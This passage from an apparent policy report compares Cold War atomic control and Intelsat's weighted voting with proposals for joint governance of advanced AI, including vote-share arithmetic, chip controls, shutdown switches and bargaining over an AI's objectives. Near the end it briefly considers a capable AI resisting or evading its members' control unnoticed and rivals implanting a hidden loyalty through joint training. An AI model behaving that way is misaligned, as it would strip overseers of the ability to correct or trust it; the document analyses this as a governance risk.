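Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. They draw on historians such as Gregg Herken for American policy and David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko for Soviet policy. They think better negotiating would not have saved the plan, but very different circumstances might have, such as equal military strength or a Soviet leadership willing to accept junior status. The evidence on American policy is better than the evidence on Soviet policy because historians have had much less access to Soviet records.

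### How Intelsat shared satellites

The United States also led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it chose not to. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It expected AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, to build a system that served mainly rich countries. A global network also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, so its favourable account calls for some caution.

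In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company mandated to build a global satellite system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. The US government had kept the talks out of the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to delay them and developing countries to demand equal votes.

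Members put up capital, paid for the service they used and earned a return on their investment. Shares and votes depended on each country's expected use, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, so the country began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. The American company COMSAT also managed the system.

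| Period | American share of votes | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 1964 | 60.1% | COMSAT |
| Guaranteed minimum under the interim agreements | 50.5% | COMSAT |
| From 1973 | No more than 40%, whatever its use | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |

The other members had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days.

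The 60-day delay could give Western Europe a temporary veto. The region had about 31 per cent of the votes, and its governments had negotiated as a bloc. If they also voted as a bloc, and Canada, Japan and Australia formed another, Europe could have stopped any important decision during those 60 days. Europe and the United States would each have had a Shapley-Shubik index of one half, and the other three countries would have had an index of zero. After that, the United States could have chosen either bloc as a partner, so its index would have risen to two thirds and each bloc's would have been one sixth. Members in fact made most decisions unanimously, but everyone knew that waiting would strengthen the United States.

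### How the other members reduced the American share

In 1964, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for an American promise to call a conference to negotiate permanent terms. Both sides expected Europe's position to improve with time. The Americans agreed because they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the Earth and need only simple ground stations.

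The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Delegates spent two years narrowing rival proposals, and a compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis of the final text. They agreed on it in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The United States could no longer pass a decision alone, and COMSAT was to give up management. Members also gained an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden.

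The IMF's members, by contrast, protected the American veto as the American share fell. Lipscy's argument about alternatives explains part of the difference. France and Germany launched their own communications satellite in 1974, and a member that could build a regional system needed Intelsat less. But they launched it on an American rocket, because Europe had no suitable one until 1979, so their alternative still depended on Washington. The promise of 1964 probably mattered too, because it meant the other members could raise the question of better terms without American permission, though it did not guarantee that they would get them.

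### Did Intelsat succeed?

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Many developing countries joined, and it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Joint ownership explains only part of this success, since COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. Joint ownership contributed more to winning foreign partners and extending the service to poorer countries.

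The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and its satellite technology was behind. It proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it in 1971, but Intersputnik remained small.

Intelsat's position weakened as its members found other ways to communicate. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in 1988. Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. The rich members lost interest in paying for this, and the end of the Cold War removed the main American motive for doing so. They privatised Intelsat in 2001.

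### Why satellites were easier to share than bombs

Baruch's plan failed and Intelsat worked because the other side risked more by accepting Baruch's plan. Baruch's plan would have taken the veto from strong states, and Intelsat set a date for renegotiation, but both gave the United States control during the transition. If the United States had broken its promise to renegotiate Intelsat, European governments would have had an expensive telephone service and too few votes. If it had abandoned atomic control halfway, the Soviet Union would have faced an American nuclear monopoly after revealing where its uranium was.

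The incentives to leave were also different. In the earlier example of two neighbours, a country gained by building a bomb while the other abstained, but a country that leaves a satellite network loses its connections to everyone who stays. Cheating was also less dangerous, because a rival satellite takes years to build, is easy to see once in orbit, and cannot destroy cities.

Intelsat's members also never had to share their most sensitive satellite technology. Their armed forces built separate satellite systems, and American export controls kept some military information from Intelsat. The atomic plan had to cover military technology, because controlling it was the plan's whole purpose.

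The two plans also differed in whether they needed the Soviet Union to work. Intelsat could begin with American allies and leave the Soviet Union out. An atomic authority could have done the same, since ten of the twelve governments on the commission voted for one, but it would not have prevented an arms race with the Soviet Union, which abstained.

Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the voting rules, the technology or the choice of partners. Separating these causes would require cases with other combinations, such as allies sharing a dangerous technology or rivals sharing a fairly harmless one. Intersputnik is a partial example of the second. The Soviet Union preferred a small system of its own to a minor place in an American one, even though joining would hardly have endangered it. This suggests rivalry can prevent joint ownership even without fear of attack,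 but Moscow also had little use for an international network, so it gave up little by refusing.

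## Which power-weighted arrangements have been proposed for advanced AI?

No international body controls an advanced AI system the way Intelsat's members controlled their satellites. Several writers have drafted rules for such a body, or for treaties that would limit who may build advanced AI. Their proposals would allocate power by money invested, give the two leading states a veto, or base power on control over the supply of chips.

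### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed voting rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can, more cheaply. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to producing advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but it would not be a founder, because including it might keep China from joining.

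Members would finance the project and stop training the most advanced models outside it. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each member's voting power would be based on its share of ownership in the project.

| Holder | Equity (%) | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
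| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 | Only if the buyer is a country |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company to hire, limits on the AI's objectives, when to deploy a model, and any amendment to the treaty. A limit on objectives might forbid an AI loyal to a single country or person.

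The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48 votes. To pass one, it would need 14.7 votes from others, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed at the original Intelsat. The nine founders together have 67 votes, a third of a vote more than the required two thirds. The eight smaller founders have nearly two votes each on average, so if one of them refused, the other founders would probably need support from outside the group.

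Shares bought by companies carry no votes. If the total excludes those shares, every other holder's percentage of the vote rises.

| Who holds the 23 points for sale | Total votes | Two thirds of the total | American share | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 59 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies only | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | 0 |

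The United States would hold two thirds of the votes alone once companies held 22 of the 23 points. If the 10 points for countries in good standing carried no votes either, it would reach two thirds once companies held 12 of the 23.

Unsold shares would have the same effect. Forethought proposes selling the 23 points in stages to pay for successive rounds of training. The United States would therefore have at least 67.5 per cent of the votes before the first sale, when members would be choosing a company and setting the first limits on the AI's objectives.

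The founders' consent would then be the only check on the United States. The United States would need the support of five of the eight other founders, so any four, such as the English-speaking allies or the chip producers, could block it. Its Shapley-Shubik index would be 4/9, or about 44 per cent, and each of the others would have about 7 per cent. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the founders' consent and requires only two thirds of the votes, which would raise the American index to 100 per cent. The omission looks like an oversight, since the main proposal is meant to constrain American power on the most important questions.

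A treaty could also count company shares in the total without letting them vote. Each share would work like a vote against, so major decisions would become harder to pass as companies bought shares. If companies held all 23 points, the United States would still need 14.7 votes beyond its own, out of only 25 available.

### What outsiders would get, and why anyone would join

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not attack members and did not train very large models without permission. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10 points of equity, half of which would be divided equally among qualifying countries and half by population. If about 180 countries qualified, Tuvalu would get about 0.03 points and India about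 1. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

China could join and buy shares but could not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. Even if China bought all 23 points, it could not block a major decision alone, since the other members would still have more than two thirds of the votes.

The case for giving the United States 52 per cent rests on what would happen without an agreement. Forethought thinks the most likely alternative is American domination of AI, through private companies or a national project. The other founders have some leverage, because they could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or keep their researchers at home. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before talks with Washington begin. Carrying out these threats would also hurt the countries making them, and Forethought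 admits that many seem unlikely today. The threats would become more believable if governments thought that staying outside the arrangement could leave them powerless.

Votes would have little effect if the United States could seize the finished system. The plan therefore puts half of the data centres outside the country and gives every founder's leadership access to switches that can shut them all down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

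Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It also worries that the project could make decisions slowly or badly, and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The treaty would be provisional, like the first Intelsat agreements, and members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

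### Buying a say in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an arrangement in 2025 that needs no new international body. In this "open global investment" model, private companies build AGI under the laws of the country where they are based, and people and governments anywhere can buy shares in them. Shareholders receive profits and influence according to how many shares they hold. Governments could choose to invest through pension funds or sovereign wealth funds.

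Bostrom describes the result as something like a dual veto, because a project would go ahead only if both the company and its host government wanted it to. A national project would need only the government's approval. But investors could not buy the host government's veto. The leading AI companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, so those two governments would hold it. A foreign government that bought a tenth of an American company could vote at shareholders' meetings but would have no say in American regulation.

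Shares do not always carry equal votes. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have classes of shares with extra votes. Suppose a company's founders own 10 per cent of its shares, with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote. For every 100 shares, the founders have 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so foreign investors could buy nine tenths of the company and still be outvoted by the founders.

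Even with one vote per share, influence would depend on how many shares a country or person could afford. The IMF gives every member some basic votes, but under a share-based arrangement, a country too poor to invest in AI companies would have none.

Critics object that the model would enrich and empower founders and early investors, some of whom they blame for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against taking wealth from people who invested under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax on gains above $1 trillion. A rate close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation and no longer fit the model.

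Another worry is that company insiders would use their position for personal gain. Bostrom answers that government officials and heads of charities do this too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. Some readers fear that new investment would speed up AI development. One suggested remedy is for governments to buy only existing shares from other investors, which gives the company no new money.

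The model's main advantage is that the companies and their owners would probably accept it, because it takes little from them. Wider ownership would spread the profits, but outsiders would gain control only if they bought enough voting shares to outvote the insiders, and even then the host government could overrule them.

### A ban run by two states

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that nobody should build superintelligence yet, either jointly or alone. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that an international body would not know either. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt development until researchers learn how to make it safe, possibly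 for decades.

The draft forbids developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. That limit is a thousandth of the level above which Forethought's project would require permission. Some existing models exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep using the models they have.

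Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical body that carries out the treaty. The two states would each have a Shapley-Shubik index of one half, and every other party would have zero. The Council could admit more members, but each would also have a veto. Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that the rules can change quickly.

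| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Urgent change to the limits, for up to 30 days | The technical body's director-general |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Consensus of the Council |
| Finding that a party broke the treaty | Consensus of the Council |
| Attack on a forbidden AI project | No approval beforehand; the Council reviews it afterwards |
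| Amendment | Consensus of the Council, without ratification by other parties |

To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would also interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

Either leading state could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. To partly offset this, the draft lets both states run their own intelligence operations and requires the technical body to give them everything it learns. If one found credible evidence that the other was cheating, it could act without a Council vote. Such "protective actions" range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, though only as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

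In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, whereas this draft keeps the veto but lets states punish without a vote. This addresses the objection that a guilty great power would block any action against itself, but it removes a protection for everyone else. The United States or China could bomb a smaller country's data centre on mistaken evidence and then veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop states from defending themselves, and that written rules, such as a ban on seizing territory, make abuse less likely.

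The draft is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else. Decision-making would be unequal. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would bind them without their consent. These parties would keep access to AI for permitted uses, while states outside the treaty could not have advanced AI chips.

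Leaving would not help a dissatisfied member much. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Daßler and colleagues suggest that an exit clause can compensate a weak state for having no veto, but this works only if leaving frees the state from the rules.

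### Objections to the ban

The political obstacles are severe. Chatham House, writing before the American and Chinese governments reached an agreement on AI in September 2026, saw no reason for the United States to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. It also argued that China could not accept outside access to its models' weights and training methods, which is the kind of access the draft would require. A developer planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and later provide copies of the model on request.

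Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, might leak secrets, and would create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They consider the present course more dangerous because, if a private company built superintelligence, one to ten people might end up controlling it.

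The draft's limits on computing would not be enough without limits on research. Each year, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took about 240 times as much computing. The draft therefore bans research that would make AI generally more capable or harder to monitor. This ban is much more intrusive than counting chips and harder to enforce, since a small group could do some of the research on ordinary computers.

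Once developers have trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, stopping new training runs is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use the existing model.

### Chips in exchange for restraint

Some proposals would use the supply of chips to enforce rules on AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them. Countries that failed this check could not import the most advanced AI chips until they complied.

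Power under this agreement would come more from controlling the supply of chips than from votes. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of advanced chips, and for many steps only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them and then broke the rules would soon fall behind.

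The suppliers would first record who owned each advanced chip, then audit sellers at random. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate from an outside party to keep working at full speed. The issuer could shut down another country's data centres without a vote. An IMF member that loses a vote can keep its own reserves, but a country whose chips need these certificates would depend on the issuer every day.

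Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips. Critics could also call it unfair because, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would divide countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The division would be less rigid than the treaty's, since a country could qualify by improving its regulation, whereas no country can now become a sixth recognised nuclear-weapon state. The agreement's fairness would depend largely on whether the suppliers judged friends and rivals by the same standard.

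American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips but do not offer access in return for safety. Belfield argues that his agreement would treat China better because it would at least offer a way to lift the restrictions. He still expects the International AI Agency to consist of American allies, without China.

China may also want the chips less than the proposal assumes. In November 2026 Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own supply. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right about both, China prefers its own weaker chips to better ones that Washington can cut off. To change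 that preference, an offer of access would have to be more reliable than a licence.

Belfield also proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies to train the most advanced models. He and Forethought both think such a project could be more legitimate than one run by a single state. He thinks it could be more secure too, but Forethought warns that involving more countries could make its secrets harder to protect. He leaves agreements with adversaries to a last phase, after the allies have combined their efforts, so China would face a coalition whose rules were already in place.

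### What exists in December 2026

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it AI.

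Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

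Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement as separate from the two countries' competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead. As he described it, the agreement limits how armed forces use AI but not how capable the AI may become, and he mentioned no way to verify it. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December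 at the G20 summit in Miami.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither body can give orders to a state or a company. Chatham House doubts that the UN can override governments on technology, and warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken what it adopts. The treaty of the new AI organisation in Shanghai has not yet taken effect.

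Chatham House expected durable rules for AI to come only after a crisis, once governments could see that doing nothing was worse than cooperating. The September agreement does not disprove this, because it was easy to accept. Neither government had to limit its AI companies, admit inspectors or give the other a vote.

None of these arrangements puts an AI system under joint control. Developers in the United States and China still decide, under their own governments' laws, which systems to train and what objectives to give them.

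## Where does the comparison break down when the bargain is over an AI's objectives?

If governments took over from developers the job of choosing a powerful AI's objectives, the goals and values that guide what it does, they would be bargaining over something no treaty has covered. The Security Council, the IMF and Intelsat divide votes, money and equipment among states, and people then carry out what the states decide. An AI's objectives would also shape how decisions are carried out.

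### Blocking a decision and setting an objective

A veto in the Security Council stops one resolution and usually leaves everything else as it was. But an AI's objectives affect every action it takes, including actions in situations that nobody foresaw during the talks. Members could not vote on each action, so they would have to agree on a general text in advance and rely on training to turn it into behaviour.

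Forethought counts the fundamental parts of this text among a joint project's major decisions. Its draft treaty defines beneficial AI as AI that improves people's reasoning and cooperation, protects individual rights, and helps people live longer and happier lives. Almost any democratic government could sign that definition because it leaves open what the system should do when these aims conflict, as when a quarantine would save lives by confining people to their homes. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a text that settled such conflicts.

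If the members block one another's proposals, the system might stay off, keep its earlier objectives, or run on whatever its developer chose. None of these defaults is neutral, and setting one decides much of the bargain in advance. Suppose two equally skilled bargainers, A and B, are dividing benefits worth 100. If the system stays off until they agree, and each would have 30 without it, they split the remaining 40 evenly and end with 50 each. If it instead runs on objectives that give A 60 and B 20, they split the remaining 20, and A ends with 70 and B with 30.

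Existing institutions have a milder form of this problem. When Russia vetoed renewing the Council's permission for cross-border aid convoys to Syria in July 2023, the permission ended, so blocking did not preserve the status quo there either. Some limits on an AI work much like vetoes. If it refuses to help design a biological weapon, the world stays as it was. But an AI that runs a power grid or defends a computer network can't keep things as they were by doing nothing. Members would do well to vote on prohibitions separately and to agree on the default before negotiating the objectives.

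### Promises after power has shifted

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that two states may fight, even though both would save lives and money by settling, because they hide how strong or determined they are or because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding more once it is stronger. The declining state therefore has a reason to fight early, even if it does not expect a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

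In an example of Fearon's model with invented numbers, two states share something that yields 1 a year. Each state values each year's yield a tenth less than the previous year's, so the whole future is worth 10. The winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. State B has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent from next year.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
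|---|---|---|
| War now | 3 | 5 |
| A lasting split, 45 per cent to A and 55 to B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Peace without a binding promise, on A's most generous terms | 8.1 | 1.9 |

In the last row, A gives B everything in the first year. From the second year on, B can get only the little that a war would then be worth to it. Both states prefer the lasting split to war, but A would abandon it in the second year, so B attacks in the first.

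Powell (2006) traces all of Fearon's commitment problems to large and rapid shifts in power. Advanced AI could produce such a shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state builds superintelligence. A share in a joint AI could also make its holder stronger in the next round of talks. In a historical parallel that Fearon gives, Finland refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war both had wanted to avoid.

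The post-war institutions never solved this problem. They have lasted because their strongest members mostly had reasons to keep enforcing the terms, and could leave or act alone when they had no such reason. An AI that carried out the bargain itself might hold the parties to their terms after power had shifted. If the AI controlled what A and B were sharing, and A could neither retrain nor overpower it, the lasting split would be possible and B would have no reason to attack.

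*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rival AIs could jointly train a successor, or that the rivals could hold a model's weights in joint custody. It concedes that inspecting the weights does not reveal how a model will behave and that one side could sabotage the successor, but argues that an agreement needs only sufficient verification, not perfect verification.

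To protect B, the system enforcing the treaty would need to control something that A wanted and could not replace. Agents that refuse to break the treaty would not be enough, because A could enforce its new demands with soldiers or with AI agents that the treaty did not cover.

An AI's ability to bind itself to a commitment would also make threats more effective. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that this could cause large losses by the standards of almost any set of goals. People often survive threats because the other side hesitates to carry them out, and a machine that was certain to act would remove that protection.

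### How permanent would the terms have to be?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions drift from their founders' intentions because the founders die, their successors care about other things, and people disagree about what the original text meant. Advanced AI could prevent much of this drift. Many exact copies of an AI system could preserve the original values and check one another for errors, and the same system could interpret the text indefinitely. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution based on such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

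A perfectly enforced bargain over an AI's objectives could produce lock-in, where the people living under an arrangement can no longer change it. The Security Council's founders defended the veto by pointing to conditions in 1945, and it is still in force. Even so, the Council gained four seats in 1965, and Intelsat's members reduced the American share of votes. A perfectly enforced bargain would allow such changes only if the parties had provided for them.

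However, temporary terms can be enough to avoid war, so a party that wants protection during a dangerous transition need not ask for permanent ones. In the example, B prefers the 45–55 split to fighting as long as it binds A for at least 21 years, even if A can dictate terms afterwards. If B received everything during the binding period, six years would be enough, and A would still do better than in a war. More patient governments would need longer binding periods.

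The drawback of an end date is that everyone knows the stronger party will shape the next terms. The AI could reduce this problem by enforcing a procedure, such as a review every ten years during which nobody may use force, while leaving the division itself open. Forethought also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but it ranks this last in a list of aims ordered roughly by importance, with political feasibility first.

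### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The parties could also express their bargain in numbers by training an AI to maximise a weighted sum of what each wants. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties have the same beliefs, every efficient policy maximises such a sum, with fixed weights. A policy is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

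Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that share an AI but disagree about how the world works, and proves that fixed weights are then inefficient. An efficient system judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the AI has since observed:

new weights, A to B = (A's old weight × A's probability) to (B's old weight × B's probability).

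If the weights start equal and A gives an event a 90 per cent chance while B gives it 10, the weights become 90 to 10 when the event occurs and 10 to 90 when it doesn't. A second success of the same kind would raise A's weight from 90 to about 99.

Parties with different beliefs may each accept an AI that favours whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to be right. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, and no fixed weighting of their interests can give both of them that much.

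Fixed weights can also be as misleading as vote shares. In the cake example, Alice gets half the cake whether her weight is 40 or 60 per cent, but all of it at 70 per cent.

Critch and Russell, with Nishant Desai, tested a simple version in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Their simulated agent crossed a frozen lake for two parties who wanted it to reach different places. The first party believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that one move in five went wrong. On a lake where every move worked, the agent headed for the second party's goal until it had seen eight successes in a row, a run to which that party would have given only about a 17 per cent chance. Then it turned towards the first party's goal. On a slippery lake, the first failed move permanently cut the first party's weight in the agent's decisions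 to zero, because that party had thought failure impossible.

Desai and colleagues observe that parties who lose in this way "may be tempted to end cooperation". This is Fearon's problem again, since the loser would like to abandon terms it accepted in advance. Critch and Russell say that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Their model also leaves out any control the parties keep over the running system. An IMF member that would lose from a quota change can refuse its consent, whereas these weights would change without a vote.

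It is also doubtful whether the parties should want the bet. Whatever the colour of the cake, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, instead of the 20 each they could have had. The bet looks better only because Alice and Bob hold contradictory beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives a related example of two politicians choosing between a reform and the status quo. Giving their tastes equal weight favours the status quo, but a principle that requires the group to respect their agreement favours the reform. Good forecasting is also not an obvious reason to give someone's interests more weight.

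The theorem does not determine the starting weights either. Critch points out that a policy serving only one party is also efficient. The parties would still have to bargain over the weights based on what each could do alone, and each might exaggerate its alternatives or misreport its beliefs. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them, which is unlikely between governments with secret intelligence.

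A minimum weight for each party, like the IMF's basic votes, would limit how much either could lose. With a minimum just above one third, Alice and Bob would always get half a cake each. They would give up the extra 7 each had expected from the bet, but neither would have much reason to break the agreement.

### Those without a seat

Governments negotiate treaties, but an AI's objectives could also affect citizens whose governments represent them badly, future generations, animals, and perhaps AI systems themselves, if some turn out to have interests. None of these groups can refuse to sign, so bargaining gives them no weight of their own. Nash's formula includes only the gains of the parties to the talks.

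Every treaty has this defect, and governments do care about outsiders to some extent. If an AI maximised a weighted sum, even mild concern could have a large effect. Suppose nine members have equal weights, and each puts nine tenths of its weight on its own interests and one tenth on the same group of outsiders. The outsiders' interests then receive a tenth of the total weight, as much as each member's own. But any member could drop its concern for the outsiders and leave the others to make up the difference.

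The omission is more serious if the terms are permanent. Most former colonies had no part in writing the UN Charter, but after independence they could vote in the General Assembly, and they helped win the four extra Council seats. People born after a lock-in could not change the terms in this way. Christiano's principle that power should follow people's stakes would give them a strong claim to a say, since they would live with the results. A treaty could reserve some weight for outsiders, forbid members to trade away basic rights, and let later generations revise the objectives. Until then, governments would still decide who spoke for the outsiders.

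### An agent its members may be unable to overrule

International officials are weaker than the states they serve. At the IMF, for example, members can withhold money or replace the managing director. A very capable AI might resist such control or evade it unnoticed. It might also fail from the start to pursue what the members agreed on. Critch notes that aligning an AI with even one person is difficult, and the work on shared objectives assumes that problem is solved.

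The division of votes matters much less if nobody has a reliable way to make the AI follow the agreement. Suppose a member would receive 52 per cent of the benefits if the AI followed the agreement and nothing if it didn't. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the AI will follow it, the member's expected share is 39 per cent. With half the benefits and an 80 per cent chance, its expected share would be 40 per cent. The member should therefore be willing to give up two percentage points of its share to make the AI five percentage points more likely to follow the agreement.

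This common interest is a good reason to expect some cooperation on safety, even between rivals. But each may suspect the other of using joint training to give the system a hidden loyalty. Each will then want its own inspectors, who will see more of the other's secrets.

Safety also conflicts with commitment. An AI enforces promises most credibly when no party can override it, but somebody must be able to correct its objectives if they contain a mistake. Under Forethought's plan, every founder can shut down the data centres, so a founder that disliked how the system applied the agreement could stop it and demand new terms. If a shutdown instead required two thirds of the members, those benefiting from a dangerous system could keep it running. The parties could make the system easy to pause but hard to rewrite, though this would work better for research than for defence, where a pause could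 leave members unprotected.

### Companies and short leads

In 1946 the United States government owned the bombs it offered to give up, but private companies hold today's most capable AI. Forethought expects a joint project to hire one or more of these companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A treaty would bind them only through national law. There are precedents for this, such as COMSAT, the private company that managed Intelsat's satellites. But Congress created COMSAT for that purpose, whereas the AI companies already have owners and customers, and know more about the technology than most governments do.

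Speed is a harder problem. Intelsat's members took more than two years to negotiate its permanent terms, and the IMF's 2010 reform took more than five to come into force, but a leading AI developer may be only months ahead of its rivals. Forethought hopes that a joint project would have a large enough lead to slow down at crucial points, and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

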